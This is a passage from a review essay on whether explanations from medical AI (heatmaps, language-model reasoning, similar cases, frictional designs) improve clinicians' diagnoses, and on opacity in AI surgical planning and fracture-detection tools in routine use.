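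The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, after they had seen the prediction and settled on an answer, so it may have had little chance to affect their decisions. Surgeons might use the heatmap more if they saw it together with the prediction. Still, this is the clearest comparison in surgery, and nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction alone.

### Heatmaps shown before the AI's answer

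Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the order. They recruited 54 students and 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. Each participant received three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand, and judged each image before and after seeing a heatmap. After judging all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with its percentage confidence, then judged the examination again.

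The researchers deliberately used a poor AI. It had done well on its original test data but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. For one abnormal examination, it gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

On examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's answer. Both changes were significant. A heatmap without an answer may be confusing because it shows which areas the network relied on but not whether it detected an abnormality there, so participants had to guess what the highlighting meant.

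The later rise is harder to interpret because participants had seen every view of the limb by the time they saw the AI's answer, and seeing more views helps with any diagnosis. The comparison before and after the heatmap is fairer, since both judgements concerned the same single image. Participants used whatever screen they had, and about 43% used a phone. This probably explains why accuracy across all the examinations was only 52% before any AI help. Radiographers at proper workstations might respond differently.

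When the AI was wrong, accuracy across the whole group fell from 62.3% to 57.5% by the end. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, also fell, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. The participants seem to have noticed that the AI was unreliable but still became less accurate when it was wrong, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown on its own.

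### Reasons written by a language model

The largest of these experiments tested written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

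| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the ranked list, the accuracy and the share who followed a wrong diagnosis refer to the first entry. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was factually correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was significant. Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

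This is the best evidence so far that an explanation can improve diagnosis, but the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct case out of 20, so radiologists in that group received better advice. If the advice changed only in that case, the correction could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

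When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this second analysis discards the cases in which the form of advice mattered most. It also leaves fewer cases, so it could easily miss a real effect.

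They conclude that reading the reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists followed the step-by-step advice and 30.6% followed the bare diagnosis, so the reasoning did not help them reject bad advice. When both were correct, about 90% of radiologists in each of these two groups followed the advice.

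The ranked list did worst, although doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering others. All the groups that received advice rated it about equally helpful, so again clinicians' ratings did not reflect what helped them.

### The 2026 review of 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers research published up to November 2025 and counts how many studies that directly measured an outcome found that explanations improved it.

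| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust rose in nearly three-quarters of the studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI output, and two of those found a benefit.

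The review's count of studies in which decisions improved probably overstates the benefit of explanations. Its examples of improvement include the similar-cases study, whose gain was not significant, and the glioma study, where almost all of the quoted rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came from the AI's prediction. Gains in the other studies may also have come from the prediction if those studies had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

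Nearly two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, Rezaeian and colleagues showed 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's assessment of breast cancer, from a confidence score to maps locating the tumour. More detail made the output harder to understand, had no effect on trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

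The review concludes that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts look more promising than heatmaps. Some direct comparisons support this. In one prostate MRI study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and similar methods poorly and found the highlighted locations inaccurate. In another, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with an interactive explanation in clinical terms. The review treats a study by Mertes and colleagues as its strongest evidence for examples, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. The study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and can't show that similar cases or counterfactuals would help a surgeon.

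Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical care or a similar setting. In 2020, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, during routine work. The model was accurate, but according to the review the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have relied on symptoms and laboratory tests, in which case no explanation of the X-ray would have mattered much. By contrast, in a study by Liu and colleagues at three centres, clinicians graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound more accurately with an AI that explained its output in real time. Neither study separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

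### How an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

A surgeon who disagrees with an AI can keep the original diagnosis or switch. For a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be wrong. Let $r$ be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Let $s_R$ be how often the surgeon switches when the AI is right, and $s_W$ how often the surgeon switches when it is wrong. The net gain in correct answers per disagreement is

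$$G = r\,s_R-(1-r)\,s_W$$

An explanation can raise both switching rates by making the AI more convincing, or it can move them apart by helping the surgeon tell good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements:

| What the surgeon sees | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 40% | 40% | 28 | 12 | 16 |
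| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 60% | 60% | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| Answer with an informative explanation | 60% | 20% | 42 | 6 | 36 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy even though it contains no useful information about which answers are wrong. It also leads to six more errors than the answer alone, in patients whom the surgeon would have diagnosed correctly. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy would consider it a success. If the AI moved to a hospital where it was right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, surgeons would make 8 fewer correct diagnoses with the answer alone than without the AI, 12 fewer with the persuasive explanation, and 12 more with the informative one.

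In a forthcoming book chapter, *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Cabitza (2027) reports that persuasive messages improved performance more than neutral ones, provided the AI was reliable. Cabitza warns that persuasive framing can also encourage automation bias in fields like obstetrics.

Several experiments suggest that ordinary explanations mostly persuade clinicians to trust the AI, whether or not it is right. Bergomi and colleagues deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified, and ten clinicians still went along with it 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw. Gallée and colleagues found that explanations made six clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. In an experiment on mammograms by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce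 their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical descriptions. The 2026 review discusses that experiment separately from its 51 studies because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

One reason is that explanations of wrong answers often look like explanations of right ones. Surgeons approved the osteoporosis network's heatmaps for all 19 of its errors. Another is that clinicians don't necessarily study an explanation more closely when they should. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. A surgeon who only glances at a heatmap may take its presence as a sign that the AI had good grounds for its answer. The Milan group uses the term "white box paradox" to describe how an explanation meant to help people scrutinize a model can lead them to defer to it.

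The two studies that the review credits with a safety benefit, one using similar cases and the other contrasting heatmaps, both come from Milan. Their tools did not recommend a diagnosis, so the studies could not test whether an explanation helps a doctor reject a wrong recommendation. Of the other four studies, two found that explanations made decisions worse, one found mixed results and one found no effect.

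### Designs that slow the reader

The Milan tools were designed to address this problem. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call the usual design "Oracular" because the software gives one authoritative answer, often with a persuasive explanation. They want clinicians to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which would widen the gap between the two switching rates in the table above. Their group proposes "frictional AI", which adds deliberate obstacles so that clinicians have to think before agreeing.

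In 2024, Cabitza and colleagues described several forms of friction. The software can offer several possible answers, or none when a case is unlike its training data. It can present the evidence for opposing diagnoses. It can make the clinician wait for its output or record a diagnosis before seeing it, as NICE suggested for fracture tools. It can also show past cases and leave the clinician to compare them with the current one. The similar-cases experiment combined the last two.

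The reasoning draws on a popular distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. A surgeon shown a single red patch on an X-ray is tempted to agree quickly, but two patches that support opposite diagnoses can't both be right, so the surgeon has to examine the X-ray again. In *Frictional AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes experiments with radiologists, Natali (2026) concludes that this kind of friction can reduce inappropriate reliance on AI without an unacceptable loss of performance.

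Asking surgeons for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's advice can also backfire, because people who commit to a diagnosis tend to defend it and may ignore a correct warning. In the similar-cases study, doctors changed only 16 of 288 answers and kept 50 of their 61 mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a first impression, but made little difference afterwards. Asking for the surgeon's diagnosis first thus protects against bad advice partly by weakening the effect of all advice, which is worthwhile if the AI is often wrong but not if it is nearly always right.

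Offering several answers doesn't reliably make people think harder either. In the language-model experiment, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a ranked list of five than when it was given alone. A ranked list still presents one answer as the best, which the contrasting heatmaps did not do. This difference may matter more than the number of options, but nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly.

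Showing doctors similar past cases can also mislead them. One film in the Milan study showed a fracture of a kind that is hard to detect on X-rays, but the past films that the software selected as most similar showed spines without fractures. Another film showed an intact spine, but the closest match showed a fracture. A doctor who relied on these matches would have missed the first fracture and perhaps ordered an unnecessary scan for the second patient, even though the software had not recommended either mistake.

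## Opacity in surgical planning

A fracture tool gives the surgeon a label and a score, and the surgeon can do little with them except agree or disagree. Planning software gives more detail. For a knee replacement, it specifies the size of each implant, the angle of each cut and how many millimetres of bone to remove. The surgeon can rotate the plan on a screen and change a number they disagree with, without knowing how the software calculated it.

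The plan doesn't show why the software chose one target over another, and surgeons often have no agreed right answer to compare it with. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022) list seven approaches to aligning a replaced knee and note that surgeons disagree about which serves patients best in the long term. For shoulder replacement, *Assessment of Inter- and Intrasurgeon Variability in Preoperative Planning* reports minimal clinical evidence for an ideal socket angle. Without an agreed answer, researchers can't count a planner's errors the way they count missed fractures, which is a problem for reliabilists too.

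### From scan to plan

*Assessment of preoperative planning and intraoperative accuracy of the AIKNEE system* describes a program for planning knee replacements. AIKNEE follows a typical sequence, which starts with building a three-dimensional model of the knee from a scan. To build the model, planning software has to separate bone from everything else, a step called segmentation. Neural networks often do this step, and they are opaque, but the surgeon can check the result by laying the outline over the scan. If the outline cuts through a bony spur, the surgeon can see that it is wrong without knowing how the network produced it.

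The software then marks landmarks on the bones and uses them to draw the mechanical axes of the thighbone and shinbone, the lines along which each bone carries load. The surgeon can see these lines but may not notice a small error. On a shinbone 360 millimetres long, placing the ankle marker 6 millimetres too far to one side tilts the axis by about one degree.

Measurements that depend on a reference plane are harder still to check. Matheron, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *The Templating Software Spectrum*, measured the same 30 shoulders with four planning programs. The average upward tilt of the socket was 1.3° in Zimmer's program and 6.0° in Materialise's. The programs mostly ranked the shoulders similarly, so they seem to measure the same thing from different starting points. A surgeon who adds a wedge behind the implant when the tilt exceeds a certain angle might therefore add it when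 using one program but not another. The researchers had no access to the algorithms that three of the programs use to define the plane of the shoulder blade. Showing the surgeon that plane and the points that define it would be a simple, useful explanation.

AIKNEE then checks that the two axes form the target alignment angle of 180°, which means a straight leg. This target is a fixed geometric rule, so a surgeon who knows the rule needs no further explanation of where the target came from. Other programs learn their targets from past plans, and nothing on the screen shows why the target is 180° rather than 177°.

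The software uses the target to work out how much bone to remove, choose an implant size and place the implant in the model. The surgeon can see whether the implant hangs over the edge of the bone, where it may irritate soft tissue, or cuts a notch in the front of the thighbone, which raises the risk of a fracture. In one case in *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, the smallest available stem was visibly too big for the patient's thighbone, and the surgeon prepared to reconstruct the bone. Problems with the ligaments are harder to see. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that their models use only the shape of the bones, so a plan can fit the bone perfectly and still leave the knee too tight.

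Finally, the surgeon edits the plan. Lambrechts and colleagues count 14 settings, seven for each of the two main components. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* describes a workflow in which the surgeon and a team of engineers can repeatedly adjust the cuts and the implant, and watch an animation of the new joint before approving the plan.

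### Fixed rules and learned preferences

Products sold as AI planners often combine learned models with fixed rules. A rule can be stated in a sentence and disputed, while a model trained on surgeons' past plans reproduces what those surgeons tended to do, which may not have been best for their patients.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared a manufacturer's fixed planning algorithm with models trained on surgeons' corrections, using data from 5,409 knee replacements by 39 surgeons. Each surgeon had corrected the algorithm's default plans before operating. The researchers trained separate models for each surgeon to predict the corrected plan from the default plan and the shape of the bones. If a surgeon habitually moved the default cut by 2 millimetres in a certain kind of knee, the model could learn to make that change in advance, and the reason for it would be the surgeon's own habit. Every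 surgeon in the dataset had at least 75 cases, so the method may not suit those who operate less often.

A planner can also use a rule to set its target and learn how to reach it. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model*, tested a proprietary model for robot-assisted knee replacement. Surgeons want suitable gaps between the cut bones on both sides of the knee, both when the leg is straight and when it is bent. The target for 98% of the gaps was 18 millimetres, based on the combined thickness of the implant parts. The model had learned from 375 earlier operations which cuts would produce those gaps. A surgeon could easily understand the 18-millimetre target, but not why the model proposed a particular set of cuts to achieve it.

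The robot's software calculated the gaps that each proposed plan would leave. Of 836 gaps in 209 knees, 77.6% were within a millimetre of the target, but all four gaps were within a millimetre in only 43.1% of the knees. Five plans included a negative cut, which would place the saw above the surface of the bone. A surgeon could question such a plan without knowing how it was produced.

In spinal deformity surgery, rods hold the spine in its corrected shape, and the software that plans how to bend them can combine published goals with a predictive model. Lu, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact and predictive value of patient specific pre-bent rods*, used Medtronic's UNiD system, which set its targets from the patient's anatomy and published goals for each age group. *Patient-specific rods in adult spinal deformity* reports that such software also predicts how the spine above and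 below the rods will respond, using a model that its makers update with new cases. The same patient could therefore get a different plan after an update. In Lu and colleagues' 20 patients, the plans would have reduced the spine's average forward lean from 64 millimetres to 2, but it measured 30 millimetres soon after surgery and 39 a year later. The surgeons could see the planned shape before operating but could not tell whether the spine would hold it.

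Learned models can also reproduce unwanted patterns from their training data. Scherer, Kausch and colleagues (2023) tested a network that plans screw placement in the lower spine in *Automatic Planning Tools for Lumbar Pedicle Screws*. It put 15 of 256 screws into a neighbouring facet joint, 12 of them at the lowest lumbar vertebra, L5. The researchers suspect that the network learned this from its training plans, in which surgeons had sometimes accepted screws close to that joint for practical reasons. They found the pattern by sorting the errors by vertebra, and say that nobody can reconstruct how the network reaches its suggestions. However, L5 may simply be difficult, as another program's screw errors were all at L5 in *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Preoperative Planning Software*.

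### How often surgeons change the plans

If opacity discouraged surgeons from using AI plans, they might reject the plans or edit them heavily. The published figures are hard to compare because some are counts of edits surgeons made and others are estimates of edits they would have needed to make. An earlier study of default knee plans by Okada and colleagues, cited by Lambrechts and colleagues, is included here for comparison.

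| Source | Plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Okada and colleagues | 45 default knee plans | Surgeons changed 91.1% |
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Knee plans for 39 surgeons | 7.13 corrections needed to the default plan, 3.76 to the learned plan |
| Hu and colleagues | 206 learned knee plans | 81.9% of gaps within 1 mm of the surgeon's final plan |
| *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* | 95 AI hip plans | The surgeon edited none before operating |
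| Scherer and colleagues | 256 spinal screws | 6% needed revision with the network, 55% with a commercial atlas-based tool |

Lambrechts and colleagues count each half-millimetre, half-degree or change of implant size as one correction, so moving a cut by 2 millimetres counts as four. The learned plans also matched the surgeon's preferred thighbone implant size more often, in 82.2% of cases compared with 68.4%. But the surgeons never saw these plans. The researchers measured how far each plan was from the final one, which the surgeon had made by editing the default. A surgeon shown the learned plan might have accepted it as it was, or changed something else. Hu and colleagues also compared their model's plans with final plans from past operations, so the same caution applies.

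The hip study involved only one surgeon, who accepted every AI plan but then departed from many of them during the operation. The implanted socket matched the planned size in 59 of the 95 hips, and the stem did in 61. The surgeon may have accepted the plans because they were good enough as a starting point, or because there seemed little reason to edit them on screen when the final decision would come in the operating theatre. Automation bias could also explain the 100% acceptance rate.

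Two of the researchers produced the spinal figures by judging which screws would need a new plan. The commercial tool's 55% includes 48 screws for which it produced no plan. Scherer and colleagues also had two experienced surgeons independently plan the same screws. The surgeons' screws differed from each other in direction by 5.3° on average, and the network's differed from the surgeons' by 4.5°. The network therefore agreed with the surgeons about as well as they agreed with each other, which is perhaps the most that can be expected when there is no accepted ideal position.

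Many of these studies have ties to the products they evaluate. Lambrechts works for Materialise, which makes planning software and controls access to the data. Three researchers in the spinal study, including Scherer, own the intellectual property in the network that performed better. *Clinical application of artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional planning* (Yang, Gao et al., 2023) compared AI planning with two-dimensional templates in 440 hip replacements and lists the company Longwood Valley MedTech among its affiliations.

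None of the studies in the table reports showing surgeons a reason for the proposed target, so we can't tell from them whether reasons would change how often surgeons edit. In a review summarised in *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence*, Wang and colleagues name black-box algorithms as a challenge to the adoption of hip planning software. Yet the surgeon in the hip study accepted 95 plans in a row from a program that uses a deep network. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that surgeons might trust the group's models more if they knew which features mattered. For the thighbone implant, these included bone width and the amount of overhang. Knowing them would help a surgeon understand the choice of size, which is already the easiest part of the plan to check.

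Studies can test whether AI planning helps even if the software doesn't explain its plans. *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that AI planning predicted implant sizes better than two-dimensional templates, and that operations were shorter with less blood loss. Agreement on size is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the surgeon who chooses the implant has usually seen the plan and may follow it. In *Performance evaluation of an AI-based preoperative planning software application*, 85.1% of AI-planned screws stayed fully inside the bone, compared with 64.9% of screws that surgeons had inserted freehand. This comparison can mislead because the AI's screws were only simulated, so they weren't subject to drilling errors.

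Some software advises on whether to perform a procedure at all, which leaves the surgeon no geometry to inspect. *When Should I Be Associating a Lateral Extra‐Articular Procedure* compared surgeons' decisions with an AI's advice on whether to add a second procedure to a knee ligament repair. An average of 91.1% of surgeons agreed with the AI on the 25 male patients, compared with 75.7% on the 15 female patients. The surgeons may have weighed sex differently from the AI, or the women's cases may have been harder. A reason for each recommendation would help here, much as it would for a diagnosis.

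### A difference of three degrees

Suppose a patient with arthritis has always had slightly bowed legs. The AI plan makes the leg straight, at 180°. The surgeon's plan leaves 3° of bow, at 177°, by tilting the cut across the top of the shinbone. The centres of the inner and outer halves of the knee are about 50 millimetres apart, so the tilt changes the depth of the cut on the inner side, relative to the outer side, by

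$$50 \times \tan 3^\circ \approx 2.6 \text{ mm}$$

If both plans leave an 18-millimetre gap on the outer side of the knee, and the surgeon's plan also leaves 18 millimetres on the inner side, the AI plan leaves only 15.4 millimetres on the inner side. With the AI plan, the surgeon would probably have to loosen the inner ligaments to balance the knee. In return, the leg would be straight, which many surgeons prefer because they expect it to spread the load evenly across the implant. Both plans are reasonable, and the surgeon can see each in full. Which explanation would help depends on where the 3° difference came from.

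The 3° could be a measurement error. The ankle marker would have to be about 19 millimetres out of place to produce 3° on its own, and the surgeon could see that by looking at the model. If the landmarks are right, the software may apply a rule that every leg should be straight. If one sentence stated that rule, the surgeon would know that the software had not considered this patient's natural bow.

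If the target came from a model of the surgeon's own habits, the most useful explanation would be similar past cases. Suppose the five most similar patients all had bowed legs, and the surgeon had left some bow in four of them. The model's proposal would look like a mistake. If the surgeon had straightened all five, they would have to consider what is different about this patient. Either way, the cases show only what the surgeon usually does, and the surgeon may not be consistent. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study in which five surgeons planned the same 40 knees more than once, and their repeated plans agreed poorly on three of the settings.

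The hardest case is a model that selects 180° over 177° because it predicts a better result. A SHAP chart dividing that prediction among age, weight and bone shape would do little to help the surgeon compare the plans, since these factors are the same under both. The surgeon needs the predicted result for each plan, with its uncertainty. If the model gave an 80% chance of a good result at 180° and 78% at 177°, with a margin of error of five percentage points on each, the surgeon would have no reason to change the plan. Even a large difference would usually need to be confirmed in a trial, since a prediction alone doesn't show that the angle causes the better result.

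Surgeons' targets also vary with the equipment. In *VELYS robotic‐assisted total knee arthroplasty*, all the surgeons aimed for a straight leg with manual instruments. With a robot, their planned angles ranged from −4° to 6.5°, and the limits they set differed between surgeons. A 3° difference between an AI and a surgeon is therefore well within the range surgeons choose for different patients.

### Guidance during an operation

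A surgeon has time to question a plan before an operation, but has only seconds to understand software that gives guidance during one. Such software has been studied most in keyhole removal of the gallbladder, where the main danger is cutting the bile duct by mistake. Several programs colour the live video to show where it is safe to cut.

These overlays can also be based on a stated rule or on learned judgement. The system in Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, follows published guidelines in highlighting an "alert zone" below a line between anatomical landmarks. A network finds the zone in the video, but a surgeon can check it against the landmarks. GoNoGoNet, described in *Computer vision in surgery*, learned to identify safe areas from expert surgeons' markings. If the area it marks in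 green as safe looks wrong, the surgeon has no rule to compare it with.

Lopes and colleagues treat overlays on surgical video as explanations that let surgeons understand why instruments target certain structures. A heatmap may do this, but a coloured safe zone is the software's output, much like the box that a fracture tool draws. That output can also be inaccurate. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* includes a network by Protserov and colleagues that found 82% of the area experts had marked as safe, but only 48% of the area it coloured as safe was within the experts' area.

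Little is known about how surgeons respond to live overlays. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, describes one group of studies that displayed landmarks to surgeons during 10 and 20 operations, and another system that ran during three operations without the surgeon seeing its output. The studies did not consistently report how often the software raised alerts or how often surgeons overrode it.

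More is known about software that checks the "critical view of safety", a set of conditions that surgeons should meet before they cut anything leading to the gallbladder. Surgeons already know the conditions and can look for themselves when the software reports that one is missing, so they have less need for an explanation of how the network reached its result. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* describes a quality improvement project that used AI to review videos of operations. The share of operations in which surgeons achieved the view rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months, though some of that rise may have come from surgeons knowing that their videos would be reviewed.

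*The digital scalpel*, a 2026 overview, describes a series of planned operations in which such a system agreed with expert assessors about the view in every case. It also warns that almost all the evidence comes from planned operations on gallbladders with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help. Most bile duct injuries happen when the gallbladder is inflamed and scarred, which makes the landmarks hard to see. The surgeon would then also find it harder to tell whether the overlay was wrong.

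## How AI fits into daily work in clinics and emergency departments

Clinicians may ignore an AI tool for reasons other than its opacity. Its result may arrive after they have decided, repeat what they already know or give no indication of uncertainty. On one view, these practical faults determine whether clinicians use AI, and explanations matter much less. Yapıcı writes that trust "is earned through workflows, not through ROC curves" (the graphs from which the AUC is calculated). Yapıcı also argues that clinicians need to know when not to trust an output, so an indication of uncertainty may help them more than a post hoc explanation. However, only three of the 73 papers in Yapıcı's review reported prospective effects on care or real-world use.

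### Knowing what to do with an output

Interviews in the Netherlands support this view. For *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians, none of them an orthopaedic surgeon, and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians said that knowing how to interpret an output and act on it mattered more than knowing how the model worked internally. They wanted to know the model's limits, which patients it suited and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. Some participants saw little value in a model that only repeated a clinician's reasoning with the same variables.

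An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out. They found the AUC hard to apply to a treatment decision, and some preferred error rates at the threshold where treatment would change. Most of this information is documentation about the model rather than an explanation of its output.

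The clinicians also tested models themselves. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This informal counterfactual explanation shows how the model uses age, but the new prediction applies to the patient only if being fit at 80 has the same effect on treatment response as being 70.

These interviews are weak evidence that clinicians don't need explanations. The interviewer asked the clinicians what information they wanted about AI, then showed them three formats for documenting a model, which may have steered them towards documentation. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked in specialised centres.

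### Fracture software in routine use

Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied RBfracture in two Danish emergency departments. The software adds a copy of each X-ray to the hospital's image archive, with a red box around any suspected fracture but no explanation. Of at most 86 eligible staff, 56 answered a survey. Despite the lack of explanation, most respondents were satisfied with the tool's ease of use (51) and preferred having it to working without it (46), and 38 trusted it to detect fractures correctly.

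They used the software less than these answers suggest. Although 38 of them read X-rays every day, only 17 used it every day. The most common reason for not using it was the delay in getting the result (21 respondents), followed by lack of trust in the output (14) and confidence in their own diagnosis (5). Some of the 14 may have distrusted the software because it didn't explain its output, but the published results don't show whether this was the case.

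The AI result took eight minutes on average to appear, and sometimes as long as 23. If a clinician already had the X-ray open, the archive didn't add the new image until the clinician closed and reopened the X-ray. By then, the clinician might have made a decision or asked a senior colleague. Jul and colleagues could not establish whether having to reopen images led staff to stop using the tool.

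AI can analyse X-rays quickly. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, a Taiwanese system needed a median of 10.6 seconds per chest X-ray, while the radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. The system ran in the background without influencing care, so its speed could not benefit patients. About three-quarters of its alarms were false, and each false alarm would have taken a clinician time to rule out.

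Other studies looked for an effect on diagnosis. At a hospital in Milan, orthopaedists read X-rays on their own at night, and a radiologist reviews them the next morning. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) compares five months of these shifts before the hospital introduced BoneView with five months after. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Budapest where radiologists could consult BoneView or ignore it.

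Two studies of AI fracture detection come from a children's emergency department in Leipzig. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) had three trainee doctors re-read 1,672 past examinations, first alone and then with RBfracture, so despite its title the study did not test use during live care. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) did test live use, making a different product available to junior surgeons on alternate days.

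| Source | What the researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jul and colleagues | Patients with a new treatment plan after next-day review | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Albano and colleagues | Patients with a missed fracture | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| Gurabi and colleagues | Fractures that radiologists found | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Deffaa and colleagues | Diagnoses revised the next day | 8.6% | 5.7% |
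| Ziegner and colleagues | Fractures that trainees missed | 13.8% | 10.7% |

Only Ziegner and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement. The average number of missed fractures per trainee fell from 129 to 100. AI corrected about 69 of the 1,672 diagnoses (4.1%), nearly three times as many as the roughly 25 (1.5%) it wrongly overturned.

The Milan study was too small to show whether the AI helped. Missed fractures fell from 16 to 13, and the number of patients whose treatment changed after the radiologist's review fell from nine to seven. (The paper gives the nine as 0.0006% of patients, but the correct figure is about 0.07%.) None of these patients needed surgery. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the researchers would need about 200,000 patients in each period, or nearly six years of night shifts before the software was introduced and nearly six years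 after. The radiologists could also see the AI's boxes when they checked the films. This may have helped them notice more of the orthopaedists' mistakes, which would hide a benefit of the software, or led them to repeat the AI's misses.

The Danish measure is crude because treatment plans can change after review for reasons unrelated to a missed fracture, and nobody recorded whether the clinician had looked at the AI result. The number of patients staff contacted the next day didn't fall significantly either.

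In the live Leipzig study, there was one fewer revised diagnosis for every 34 children seen with AI. This difference may not be real, since the results are compatible with anything from a 63% reduction to a 19% increase. Relevant changes in treatment were rare, with eight among 405 children without AI and one among 262 with it. With or without AI, junior surgeons were equally confident, called a senior colleague about as often, and kept children in the department for about as long. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that the likely benefit would justify a larger trial at a hospital like theirs.

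The Budapest results are the most relevant to explanation. With BoneView available, the radiologists missed 57 of 567 fractures, all of which the software had detected. The software missed 37 fractures that the radiologists found and raised about 31 false alarms. Many of the 57 fractures the radiologists missed were probably additional fractures in patients who already had one diagnosed, since they missed every fracture in only about 20 patients. The radiologists may have overruled the software or never looked at its result, and a good explanation could have helped only if they had looked. Logging when clinicians open the AI result would distinguish these cases.

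A trial in four British hospital trusts should provide better evidence of benefit. According to *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, a protocol from August 2026, the trusts will switch fracture software on and off by the month, and researchers will count inappropriate healthcare contacts. The trial compares care with and without AI, so it won't show whether explanations add anything.

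### Why novices gain more than specialists

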